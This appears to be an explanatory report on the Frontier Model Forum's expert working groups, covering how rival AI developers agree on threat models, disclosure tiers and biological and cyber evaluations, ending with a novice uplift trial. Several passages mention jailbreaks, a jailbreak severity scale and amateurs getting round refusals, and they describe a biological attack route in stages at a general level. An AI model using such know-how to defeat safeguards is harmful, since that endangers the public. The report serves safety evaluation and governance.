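# Expert working groups and shared safety practices among competing AI developers

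## What these working groups are and how they began

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit funded by six competing AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Annual Report* for the financial years 2024 and 2025, FMF held "bi-monthly" meetings at which biosafety experts from inside and outside its member companies worked on threat models, evaluations, thresholds and safeguards. FMF publishes no minutes that would show whether "bi-monthly" means twice a month or every two months. It names three documents that the meetings helped inform: a classification of biological safety tests (December 2024), a scheme for deciding which test results to make public (March 2025), and a brief on when a model's biological abilities call for more caution (May 2025).

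In this report, an expert working group is a standing or recurring meeting of specialists from several organisations to produce shared guidance. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) runs such groups on several subjects besides biology, and governments and open research bodies run comparable ones. The guidance reaches the public mostly as short issue briefs and longer technical reports. By the end of July 2026, the FMF's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports.

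The groups deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. The Frontier Model Forum uses a broader definition to decide who may join. It counts any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company can trail the leader by up to about a year and still qualify.

### Threat models, evaluations, thresholds and safeguards

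A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what route, and what help they would need. In biology, it might describe one person with some university training who wants to grow a dangerous virus but keeps failing at the laboratory bench. Once the experts have written that down, they know what to look for in an AI model. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph might help this person a great deal, while one that can only recite a textbook would help little.

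An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. With a grant from a research fund that FMF's founding companies helped finance, the biosecurity group SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the ability just described. The test has 322 questions on practical troubleshooting in virus research, many with original micrographs and photographs. In other evaluations, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. Still others compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet and a library. These comparisons measure uplift, which is the increase in what a person can achieve with the model over a stated baseline of other resources.

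A capability threshold links test results to action. It is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a company must assess the model further or add safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, running a second program that screens users' requests and the model's answers, or restricting a capability to vetted customers.

Each of these depends on the one before it, as FMF found when it turned to nuclear security. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026) summarises workshops that FMF held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation. The nuclear experts readily named the worst outcomes, which were the theft of material usable in a bomb and sabotage that releases radiation. The difficulty was in working out the steps between an attacker's intention and those outcomes.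 Much of what the industry knows about the weak points of its plants is sensitive or classified, and a developer who cannot see it has trouble tracing the pathways to harm, designing evaluations or setting a meaningful threshold. The experts were also unsure about safeguards. Developers could remove some information from their models, or nuclear operators could make less of it public, but nobody had established which industry was better placed to act. The experts added that a would-be bomb-maker mainly lacks material, not knowledge, so guarding the plants might do more good than testing the models.

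### Best practice, standard and law

FMF's groups produce best practices, which are recommendations that a company can ignore without breaking any rule. A standard is more formal. A recognised body writes it by a set procedure, in terms precise enough for an outsider to check whether a company conforms, and customers may ask for a certificate of conformity. A law applies whether or not a company agrees with it, and the state can punish a breach.

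In practice the three overlap. Best practices often become the basis for a standard, and a standard gains legal force once a statute or contract refers to it. FMF's mandate is to identify best practices and support the development of standards, though its mission statement defines neither term. In September 2025, for instance, it sent comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on the outline of a draft standard for testing AI systems.

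A self-regulatory organisation, which lies somewhere between a standard and a law, is run or funded by an industry and sets and enforces rules for its own members. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a press report that three of FMF's four founders hope to launch such a body by early 2027. It would be modelled on FINRA, which polices brokerage firms in the United States. Stan's outlet had not verified the report, and the planners have not said what enforcement powers the body would have. If the report is right, the three founders want something firmer than the advice FMF gives.

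### Why rivals would cooperate

The companies in these groups compete for the same customers and researchers, but they exchange information about safety partly because they share a reputation and a regulator. If one company's model helped somebody cause a disaster, the public and the legislature would probably not distinguish much between companies. No such disaster has tested this argument directly, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine developers, describes a suggestive episode. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of an Anthropic model, Fable 5, within days of its public release. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The Institute does not claim that the order led to the later restrictions, but a government alarmed by one company's model has good reason to inspect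 the next company's.

The Frontier Model Forum put the point more gently when Amazon and Meta joined, saying that its members wanted to get safety right because it was the right thing to do and because safer AI would be more useful.

AI developers have a common interest in safety, but competition discourages each of them from acting on it alone. A developer that holds back a finished model for two months of extra testing is the only one to lose customers and prestige from the delay, while its rivals enjoy much of the benefit if the testing averts a scandal. Each rival can reason the same way, so they may all end up testing less than they would have chosen had the others been bound to do the same. There is good evidence that companies do reason like this. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally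 when a model approached a danger threshold, and that some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently called for the option of a pause, on the condition that several well-resourced companies, in several countries, stop together under terms that each can verify.

Shared guidance eases this problem but does not solve it. A company no longer has to guess how much testing its rivals consider reasonable, and its safety staff can point to the common document when colleagues ask why a launch is late. But a rival can endorse the document and then quietly skip the expensive part. Voluntary groups are therefore probably most useful where companies do not yet know what to do, and least useful where they know but would rather not bear the cost.

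The remaining reason is knowledge. Developers can test a model before anyone outside has seen it, and they can observe how people try to misuse it afterwards. Chris Meserole, FMF's executive director, emphasized this in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he said he had joined FMF because he believed the world would need trusted channels to carry information about capabilities and risks out of the industry. His footnotes support this point, since he relied on reports from Google and Anthropic for the claim that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea already use AI agents in their operations.

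Yet the same testimony shows that secrecy is only part of the problem. Meserole argued that the cyber abilities of the newest models followed a trend of nearly two years and should have surprised nobody, and he drew much of his evidence from published work. For example, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had used the leading models of spring 2025 to find 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. Policymakers could have read that paper, but not the results of developers' own tests on unreleased models, which are hard to get without the companies' cooperation. Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have at least begun to share such information with one another. The FMF's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported on a voluntary agreement, made in March 2025, that allows them to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities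 specific to frontier AI.

### From four founders to six members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023. In their joint statement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to advance technical evaluations and to build a public library of solutions to support industry best practices and standards. They also planned a charter, an executive board, and an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds to guide the Forum's priorities. The executive board has one representative from each member company, but the FMF's annual report names no advisory board.

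Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* called the new body "mostly symbolic", because no government could enforce its rules, and noted that Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were absent. Meta joined on 20 May 2024, along with Amazon, but xAI is still not a member.

At a summit in Seoul that same month, AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, public but voluntary promises that gave the groups much of their agenda. Each signatory promised to publish a frontier AI framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, which thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches one. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed, so six competitors had to write the same kind of document by the same deadline. FMF opened a workstream on the subject and published a brief on the components of a framework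 in November 2024, followed by another on thresholds on 7 February 2025. The timing suggests that the briefs were meant to help the companies draft their frameworks, but it does not show that any company drafted differently because of them.

By August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had five workstreams. Three covered particular domains: biology, cyber attacks, and the security of the models themselves against theft and tampering. The other two covered general safety evaluations and safety frameworks. In biology and cyber, the work began with a standing group of the companies' own specialists, and the biology stream added workshops with researchers from universities, industry and government. The annual report lists only four streams (AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI Security and Frontier AI Frameworks), with evaluations no longer separate. The Forum's 2026 website lists five again, with a new stream on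 nuclear and radiological threats. According to the *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the Forum will publish material from this stream only after careful review by domain experts, since publication could itself create a hazard.

### Who may join, who is missing and what it costs

A company that wants to join must meet three criteria, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out. It must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a safety record, which involves several things:

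- a public acknowledgement that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, with published guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
- internal safety reviews that may delay or suspend a model's deployment;
- support for outside safety research, including evaluations by third parties.

Finally, it must commit itself to taking part in FMF's workshops and to paying towards its work for at least three years.

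Meserole gave the same six names in June 2026. Five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index are not on the list: xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai in China. It is unknown whether any of them has applied. Judging by their public record, several would struggle to meet the requirement to publish guidelines. The institute reported that none of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. xAI has a framework, but the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team behind it.

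The four FMF members in the index, which does not cover Amazon or Microsoft, scored between C+ and D+, while the five non-members scored D- or F. This does not show that membership raised the scores, because the Forum admits only companies that can already show a safety record. The gap itself is more troubling for shared practice, because the Forum's six American members write guidance for themselves, and that guidance does not oblige the developers with the weakest records to take part.

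FMF is small. It has the tax status of a US business league, is funded by its members' fees and has a policy against lobbying. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. It spent 55 per cent of its budget on programmes in one of those years and 61 per cent in the other, and most of the rest on administration. Research grants come from a separate $12 million AI Safety Fund, to which the four founding companies and several philanthropists contributed. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. FMF has managed the fund directly since its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

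## Who takes part and how a group reaches agreement

FMF has described in general terms whom it consults, and it publishes the results. It has said much less about how employees of six competitors agree on a text. The March 2025 brief on reporting tiers is the best example of this process, because some months earlier FMF had publicly raised the question of how much of a biological safety test a company should disclose, and because the brief records some of the disagreement.

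### From a question to a published brief

In August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) listed some decisions that evaluators of AI models often face: how much testing is enough, whether to measure all the risk a model poses or only what it adds to existing risks, and how much of their methods and data to disclose. The March brief addresses disclosure, but only for biology. FMF has not said who chose that subject.

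An outside deadline probably prompts the work sometimes, as the Seoul commitments seem to have done for the briefs on frameworks. A question may also start inside one company. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. It had worked on the draft with partners in a project called Glasswing. FMF then issued its own draft scale. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Tom's Hardware called the two documents "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved in FMF's.

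The standing groups consist of people who do the work in question. In cyber, for example, they are the companies' leads for threat modelling and evaluation. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) also seeks outside researchers and practitioners in virology, microbiology, bioengineering and pandemic preparedness, though its *AI-Bio Workstream* page names no individuals. The company staff and outside experts met "bi-monthly", according to FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. This could mean every two months or twice a month, which would be 12 or 48 meetings if they ran throughout the two financial years.

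The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) also gathers views through workshops and interviews. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024) drew on both, with safety experts from FMF's member companies. How much FMF credits outsiders seems to depend on the subject. On 20 December 2024 it published two classifications of safety tests, one general and one for biology. The general one, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, acknowledges the public literature and experts from across the Forum. The biological one also acknowledges "a diverse group of external experts". The companies may have felt a greater need for outside biologists than for outside evaluators.

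This way of giving credit has hardly changed since. The Frontier Model Forum used a similar phrase in July 2025 for a brief on biological safeguards, and again in July 2026 for one on AI agents and biological tools. Readers can't tell from such a phrase whether an outside virologist came to ten meetings or answered one email.

Drafting is the least understood part of the process. FMF publishes no attendance lists and no record of votes, if the groups vote at all. It has not explained who writes the first draft, whether the outside experts see it, or what happens when one of them objects to a sentence. It is also unclear whether the executive board must approve a text. Board approval would matter because scientists write the briefs, while the board members' work includes managing their companies' relations with governments. Anthropic's representative is its head of global affairs, OpenAI's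 is its head of national security policy, and Google DeepMind's runs frontier policy and public affairs.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) promises to publish its biological and nuclear work only after domain experts have reviewed it. The review is meant to avoid information hazards, in which true information reaches people who could misuse it, and attention hazards, in which a publication gives someone the idea of looking for such information. FMF's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* sets a looser purpose for review, which is to make sure that documents "contribute constructively" to safety practice. FMF does not identify the reviewers in either case, so outsiders cannot tell whether material was removed because a biologist considered it dangerous or because a company found it inconvenient.

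FMF publishes the finished brief on its website, usually with an invitation to further discussion. According to Tom's Hardware, FMF published its jailbreak scale as unfinished work, asked for comments by 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

### What the footnotes reveal about the decision rule

Testers often try to get more out of a model with what FMF calls model enhancements, such as connecting it to software tools or training it further on the subject. A test without them may underestimate what a determined user could achieve, so other researchers need to know which ones the testers used. But those details might also help somebody make a model more dangerous.

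The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* puts these details in a middle tier, open to trusted networks but not to the public. According to a footnote, many experts wanted public disclosure, but there was "not sufficient consensus" for it.

This is the best public evidence of how FMF decides. The experts were divided, and support from "many experts" was not enough to move an item into the public tier. The information went to the smaller audience because FMF had designed the tiers to be precautionary, and it recommends wider circulation only where there is high confidence that no hazard will follow.

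The footnote covers only one decision in one brief, and we can learn little more from it about how the group reaches agreement. "Many" could mean five experts out of 30 or 25 out of 30, and if it was five, a simple majority vote would have given the same result. FMF does not say whether the doubters were biologists afraid of misuse or companies protecting their methods. The wording is consistent with a unanimity requirement, a two-thirds vote or an editor's impression that the experts were divided.

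When a group needs consensus to change something, deadlock favours whoever is content with the fallback, which is what happens if the group can't agree. In the disclosure case, the fallback was restriction, which suited the cautious side. If the same people deadlocked over a new testing duty, each company would presumably carry on as before, and the cautious side would lose.

In the same brief, FMF also warned that experts might still dispute where any category was placed. It reported that some experts argued a company should disclose more when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because such results reveal little sensitive information and outsiders need the details to check the claim. FMF did not make this a recommendation. It described the whole approach as a preliminary, emerging expert consensus, which is fair given the footnotes, but a reader who saw only the word "consensus"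 in a later summary would miss how much was unsettled.

### Six firms and one rule

An invented example shows how much the decision rule can matter. Suppose six firms are negotiating a rule on testing, with strictness measured from 0 (no rule) to 10. Each firm will accept any rule up to its limit and none above it. The limits are 2, 3, 5, 5, 6 and 8.

| Support required | Strictest rule that passes | Firms that accept it |
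|---|---|---|
| All six firms | 2 | 6 |
| Five of the six | 3 | 5 |
| A majority (four of the six) | 5 | 4 |

The majority result is also the median, since the two middle limits are both 5. Unanimity gives 2, so the choice of procedure changes the limit by three points even though no firm has changed its position.

Under unanimity, the most reluctant firm sets the rule for everyone. If the firm at 8 became willing to accept 10, the rule would not change. If a seventh firm joined with a limit of 1, the unanimous rule would fall to 1, while the median would stay at 5. FMF could face a similar problem if it admitted developers with weaker safety records, because its guidance would reach more companies but might be less demanding. Unanimity also rewards bluffing, since the firm at 2 can lower the rule to 1 by pretending that 1 is its limit.

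Majority voting would not easily solve the problem, because FMF's best practices are not binding and the two outvoted firms could ignore a rule of 5 or leave. A voluntary body therefore has good reason to look for wording that every member can accept, and it can find such wording in several ways without settling for 2.

One option is to divide the rule into tiers. All six firms accept a baseline of 2, and the four that can live with 5 accept an advanced level of 5. If those four keep to the advanced level, the average strictness is (4 × 5 + 2 × 2) / 6 = 4, twice what a uniform unanimous rule would achieve. But if they fear losing ground to the other two, they may all settle on the baseline, which would bring the average back to 2.

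An optional clause is even easier to agree on. Six firms that test at different levels can all sign a rule that requires level 5 "where appropriate", because the firm at level 2 expects to decide for itself when level 5 is appropriate. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) uses similar language. It covers how companies can arrange outside assessments "where appropriate", and suggests that in appropriate contexts these "may help" to build confidence in safety claims. FMF also presents the report as an outline of its members' practices, which requires even less agreement, since all six firms can endorse an accurate description of the range of their testing.

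Vague wording weakens an agreement the most. If the text calls only for "rigorous testing", each firm can interpret the phrase to suit itself, and no outsider can show that any of them fell short. A firm that favors more testing may do a great deal of it, but it might have done so without the agreement.

Flexible language can have an honest purpose, however. FMF called its reporting guidelines "general rather than absolute", and it marked eight of the 18 categories of information with an asterisk to show that the proper tier may depend on the results. A category that is usually harmless can contain one dangerous finding, so a rule without exceptions would be worse. But the text needs to identify the condition that triggers an exception. FMF did so for the names of the models tested, which companies should normally publish but should withhold if the results expose a weakness that could significantly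 increase biological risk. This gives people a specific condition to apply, even if they disagree about whether a given weakness meets it.

### What a Delphi study would add

Researchers who want a group judgement without the pressures of a meeting often use the Delphi method. Each expert answers the same questions anonymously and gives reasons. The organisers send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts may revise their answers. After several rounds, the organisers publish the result, including any remaining disagreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using this method: anonymity weakens the pull of conformity and status, and repeated rounds remove disagreements that arose only because people had understood a definition differently.

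In their own study, a large recent example, they recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and the experts assessed only those in areas they knew, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers. To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the group's answers and one another's anonymous comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three rounds.

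On average, the experts estimated a 21.5 per cent chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new measures. Examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimate fell to 12 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first average, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, doesn't show how much individual experts disagreed, and they differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were.

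Saeri and colleagues also defined consensus numerically. When experts rated on a five-point scale how vulnerable a group was to a risk, or how responsible for dealing with it, at least 90 per cent of the answers had to lie within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent exactly on it. Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent of the ratings met this test, compared with only 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable". The experts agreed much more often at the extremes of the scale than in the middle, a difference that the phrase "not sufficient consensus" conceals.

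Their figures deserve some caution. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and earlier research found that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger", and warns against treating a defence as effective because a panel favoured it. It also says a good study should report how the organisers defined an expert, how many people took part and how many dropped out, when the rounds were to stop, and which statistic established consensus. FMF's brief on reporting tiers included none of these.

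A group need not aim for consensus. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in two rounds in mid-2024, and used the first round to find out where they disagreed most. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a version of a related method in which the experts also meet. Each expert first makes a private estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then leads a discussion of the points on which the estimates differ most, after which the experts may revise their figures. This method would probably suit FMF best, since its specialists already meet and would only need to write down their judgements before and after the discussion.

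If they had done so for model enhancements, FMF could have reported how many experts favoured public disclosure, how many of those worked for member companies, and how many changed their minds after hearing the arguments about misuse. Private estimates would also help separate a specialist's opinion from an employer's position. In the example of the six firms, the safety lead at the firm with a limit of 2 may personally think that 5 is right. If most of the private answers clustered around 5 and the published rule set the limit at 2, readers would learn that the companies' positions had kept the limit below what most of the experts thought right. Anonymity would be hard to protect in such a small group, though, because colleagues may recognise each other's arguments.

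The reluctant firm could still refuse to accept anything, whatever the spread of estimates, and further rounds would not produce evidence that nobody has. Scores can also omit the conditions attached to an opinion. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists the loss of conditional nuance and inconsistent definitions of consensus among the common weaknesses of consensus methods. An expert who thinks "publish this once the company has fixed the weakness" has no obvious place on a five-point scale, and FMF's asterisks work better in this respect.

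### Who chooses the experts and the questions

A Delphi panel is only as representative as the list of people its organisers invite, and the companies control the Frontier Model Forum's lists. The advisory board that the founders promised in 2023 might have reduced that control, but the Forum's *Our mission*, the page that describes its governance, does not mention one. Critics can fairly object that the companies under discussion choose both the experts and the questions.

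A convenor's choice of participants can affect the result even when everyone is honest. If the convenor invites only biologists who already believe that a risk is manageable, they will sincerely agree that it is. The choice of question matters at least as much. A group asked to decide which test results to publish can do so without saying whether the company should have released the model.

The Delphi study offers a rough check on the agenda of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The five risks that the study's panel judged most severe included competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers release unsafe systems, and the concentration of power in the hands of those who control AI. Judging by the titles on FMF's publications page, none of its briefs or technical reports has focused mainly on either risk. FMF can reasonably answer that its mandate is mainly about chemical, biological,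 radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and that a body of six large competitors would be an odd judge of its own members' power. But that means someone else has to convene the experts on those two risks.

The usual reply to objections against including company staff is that only they know the current systems. Semafor's opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, about a US government plan for vetting new models, argues that the private sector has far more study and knowledge of AI safety. This is convincing for many factual questions. An outside virologist can judge whether a model's advice would work in the lab, but may not know what an unreleased model can do. A group without company staff would risk writing guidance for outdated systems.

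The reply is much weaker on how much risk is acceptable, and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) appears to agree. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says that settling the trade-offs between risk and benefit requires "inclusive public discourse and diverse stakeholder input". Inside knowledge also doesn't explain why the companies should choose the outsiders. Saeri and colleagues published their entry requirements and let people nominate themselves, and the European Union put independent chairs in charge of drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. FMF could keep all its own specialists in the group and let a university or scientific academy choose the other members.

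## Agreeing on threat models and evaluation methods

Experts can't agree on much until they have settled what threats they are worried about and how they would detect them. Two companies may both report that they tested a model for biological risk, even if one gave it a multiple-choice exam and the other watched students use it in a laboratory. FMF has issued several publications since 2024 to try to make such claims comparable.

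### From a threat model to a test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 technical report, describes how companies turn a threat into a test. They begin with a broad domain, such as biological weapons or cyber attacks, and work with specialists on detailed scenarios, which usually draw on historical cases and on expert views of what models will soon be able to do. A usable scenario divides the actor's route to harm into stages. For biology, the Forum's December 2024 classification used six stages: forming the idea, designing the agent, acquiring materials and equipment, building the weapon, releasing it, and amplifying its effect on society. The specialists identify the stages at which similar actors usually fail, and the testers check whether the model would enable them to succeed.

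An invented example shows why the weakest stage matters most. Suppose an amateur must get through four stages and has a 90, 80, 10 and 50 per cent chance of managing them. If the stages are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 3.6 per cent. A model that makes the first stage certain raises this only to 4 per cent. A model that lifts the third stage from 10 to 20 per cent raises it to 7.2 per cent, twice the original figure. The third stage is the bottleneck, and a company that tested only the first would miss most of the danger. (Real stages are rarely independent, since somebody who is clumsy at one laboratory task will probably be clumsy at the next.)

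The test also depends on which actor is assumed. A well-resourced group might remove a model's safety training, whereas an amateur would rely on common jailbreaks and easily found tools. Even an amateur can often get round a refusal, so the Frontier Model Forum considers it good practice to test a version of the model that rarely refuses. Otherwise testers may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. The actor's route to a weapon matters as well, because building one requires different kinds of help from stealing one.

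The same reasoning applies to cyber attacks, though the common tests cover some steps of an attack better than others. Many are "capture the flag" exercises, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. A model might solve many of these and still be no help in keeping a real intrusion hidden, so some evaluations test evasion separately. All six member companies name advanced cyber threats as a key risk in their frameworks, but in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) they still describe setting and evaluating cyber thresholds as challenging.

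### Sorting the biological tests

In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum classified biological tests by method and domain. It recognised three main methods, each of which can fail in a different way.

| Method | What goes in | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of questions or tasks, usually with automatic marking | How models compare with one another | A good answer on paper may not help a person at the bench |
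| Red-team exercise | Specialists who probe the model interactively, often acting out an attack | What a determined user could extract, and whether safeguards hold | Failure may reflect the testers' limited time or skill |
| Controlled study | One group of people with the model and a similar group without it | Uplift over other resources | A small study can miss a real effect |

The domains range from harmless to alarming. Tests of scientific knowledge cover general biology, and tests of scientific reasoning cover research skills such as interpreting a graph or reviewing the literature. Tests of hazardous knowledge check whether a model can supply what an actor needs at one of the six stages, including the practical know-how to fix a step that has gone wrong. Tests of automated processes check whether the model can carry out a step by itself. Developers run many of these tests after training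 a model but before adding safeguards, so a worrying score may not apply to the finished product. They can repeat a test with the safeguards in place to see what the safeguards fail to block.

FMF's appendix lists 18 public evaluations from 2023 and 2024. Twelve used benchmarks, six used red-teaming and six used controlled studies (some combined two methods). The list is not exhaustive, but the preference for benchmarks is unsurprising because they are easier to repeat than controlled studies, which need many participants.

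Readers can use the classification to ask which method and domain a company's safety claim is based on, though it doesn't require anyone to run a particular test. The Frontier Model Forum said it would next map specific threat models onto the scheme to find gaps in existing tests. No title on its publications page suggests that it has published such a map.

### Relative, bottleneck and threat simulation assessments

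A single test is rarely enough to determine whether a model is dangerous. The April 2025 report therefore covers assessments, in which a company runs several evaluations and uses the results to judge whether the model has a dangerous capability listed in the company's framework. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the company has already evaluated. It uses mostly automated benchmarks and can take only days. The company can conclude that the risk is acceptable if the new model is less capable than one it considered safe without safeguards. It can also conclude this if the new model is about as capable as one that particular safeguards made safe and will have the same safeguards. This assessment is often enough for a model well behind the frontier.

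The comparison can go wrong in many ways. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the benchmark may be so easy that all good models score near 100 per cent. Old benchmarks can also miss new kinds of ability. For example, a model that has just learned to interpret images might be more useful in a laboratory even if its scores on written tests have fallen. Small increases can also accumulate without triggering deeper testing. If a developer accepts any rise of up to three points, and five successive models each score three points above the last, the fifth will be 15 points above the model that experts originally studied. FMF notes that developers may fix in advance an increase in performance, or a period of time, that triggers a fuller assessment. A limit on the increase would catch this problem if developers measured from the original model rather than the previous release.

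When a comparison is inconclusive, a company can run a bottleneck assessment. Specialists identify an ability that actors usually lack, and testers measure whether the model has it using benchmarks, red-teaming and sometimes controlled trials, often with human experts as the baseline. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. The result is more conclusive when the model clearly lacks the ability, because the obstacle is still there and the company has some reason to relax. If the model has the ability, other obstacles may remain, so companies usually add precautionary safeguards or test further.

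A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the specialists chose the right obstacle to test. FMF gives the example of a model that is poor at thinking up new biological threats but helps with another step that nobody tested. Two models that each fail alone may also succeed together, with one supplying the ideas and the other the practical details. A model that fails now may pass six months later because somebody has published a better way of prompting it. FMF suggests leaving a margin for such improvements or treating the result as valid for a limited time.

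The third kind, a threat simulation assessment, has people or models attempt a large part of the route using safe substitutes for the dangerous steps. One of FMF's examples compares biology novices who have AI assistance with novices who have only ordinary online resources. FMF considers this the most direct measure of risk widely available, because it does not depend on guessing the bottleneck correctly. But it is slow and expensive, and a study with too few participants may miss a real effect. It can also overestimate the risk, because participants receive a working laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to obtain alone.

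FMF's report offers companies a common set of names and a long list of mistakes to avoid, but it does not choose between methods. FMF presents it as a field-wide perspective and accepts that any method which rigorously connects evidence to a conclusion about safety "may be equally valid". It says that "some developers" may "at times" choose to register a test plan in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the analysis afterwards. FMF has a reason for this caution, since researchers often discover a flaw in an experiment only while running it. Still, a company could follow the report faithfully and produce results that its rivals could not compare with theirs.

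### Two benchmarks from the AI Safety Fund

A shared test does more than shared vocabulary to make results comparable, and the AI Safety Fund has paid for at least two. The better known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which is based on the premise that practical troubleshooting is the bottleneck. PhD-level virologists wrote and validated the questions to be hard to answer with a web search, according to *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, whose staff helped build the test.

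The virologists who sat the test averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 per cent, and all but one of the leading models beat the human average. On questions from each virologist's own speciality, o3 did better than 94 per cent of them. Time's *New Lab Partner* reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 per cent.

The test is hard enough that specialists got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, and o3, which outscored them, still got 56 per cent wrong. A person who followed its advice through a long experiment would probably have gone wrong somewhere. But the test is also much less reassuring than it was, because a bottleneck assessment can support a claim of low risk as long as the model performs well below expert level, and by the spring of 2025 most leading models no longer performed that far below experts.

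Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models ten times each on eight benchmarks. On the text-only questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, the top score more than quadrupled between the models of November 2022 and those of April 2025. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) placed its own model among the highest performers on the text-only questions, on which experts scored 21.1 per cent. Its full version of the test has 279 questions, compared with 322 in the original, and 107 of the 279 are text-only. A score on those 107 is not directly comparable with o3's 43.8 per cent, even though both are reported under the same test name.

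The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, from the firm Nemesys Insights, is broader. Its roughly 1,000 prompts follow the chain of steps behind a bacterial threat, so developers can find the steps where a model helps most and put safeguards there first. This is close to the mapping of threats onto tests that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had promised. FMF's annual report gave no model scores for the benchmark and described the dataset and research papers as forthcoming, pending a review for information hazards. Until other people can use the benchmark, they can do little to check whether it tests the right steps.

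### A trial with 153 novices

Neither benchmark involves people attempting a task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative check on what the benchmarks mean for real users, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked alone, without written protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones.

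The tasks imitated the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless substitutes. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to be meaningful. Yet Hong and colleagues had chosen the models, which included o3, partly for their high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the safety classifiers were switched off.

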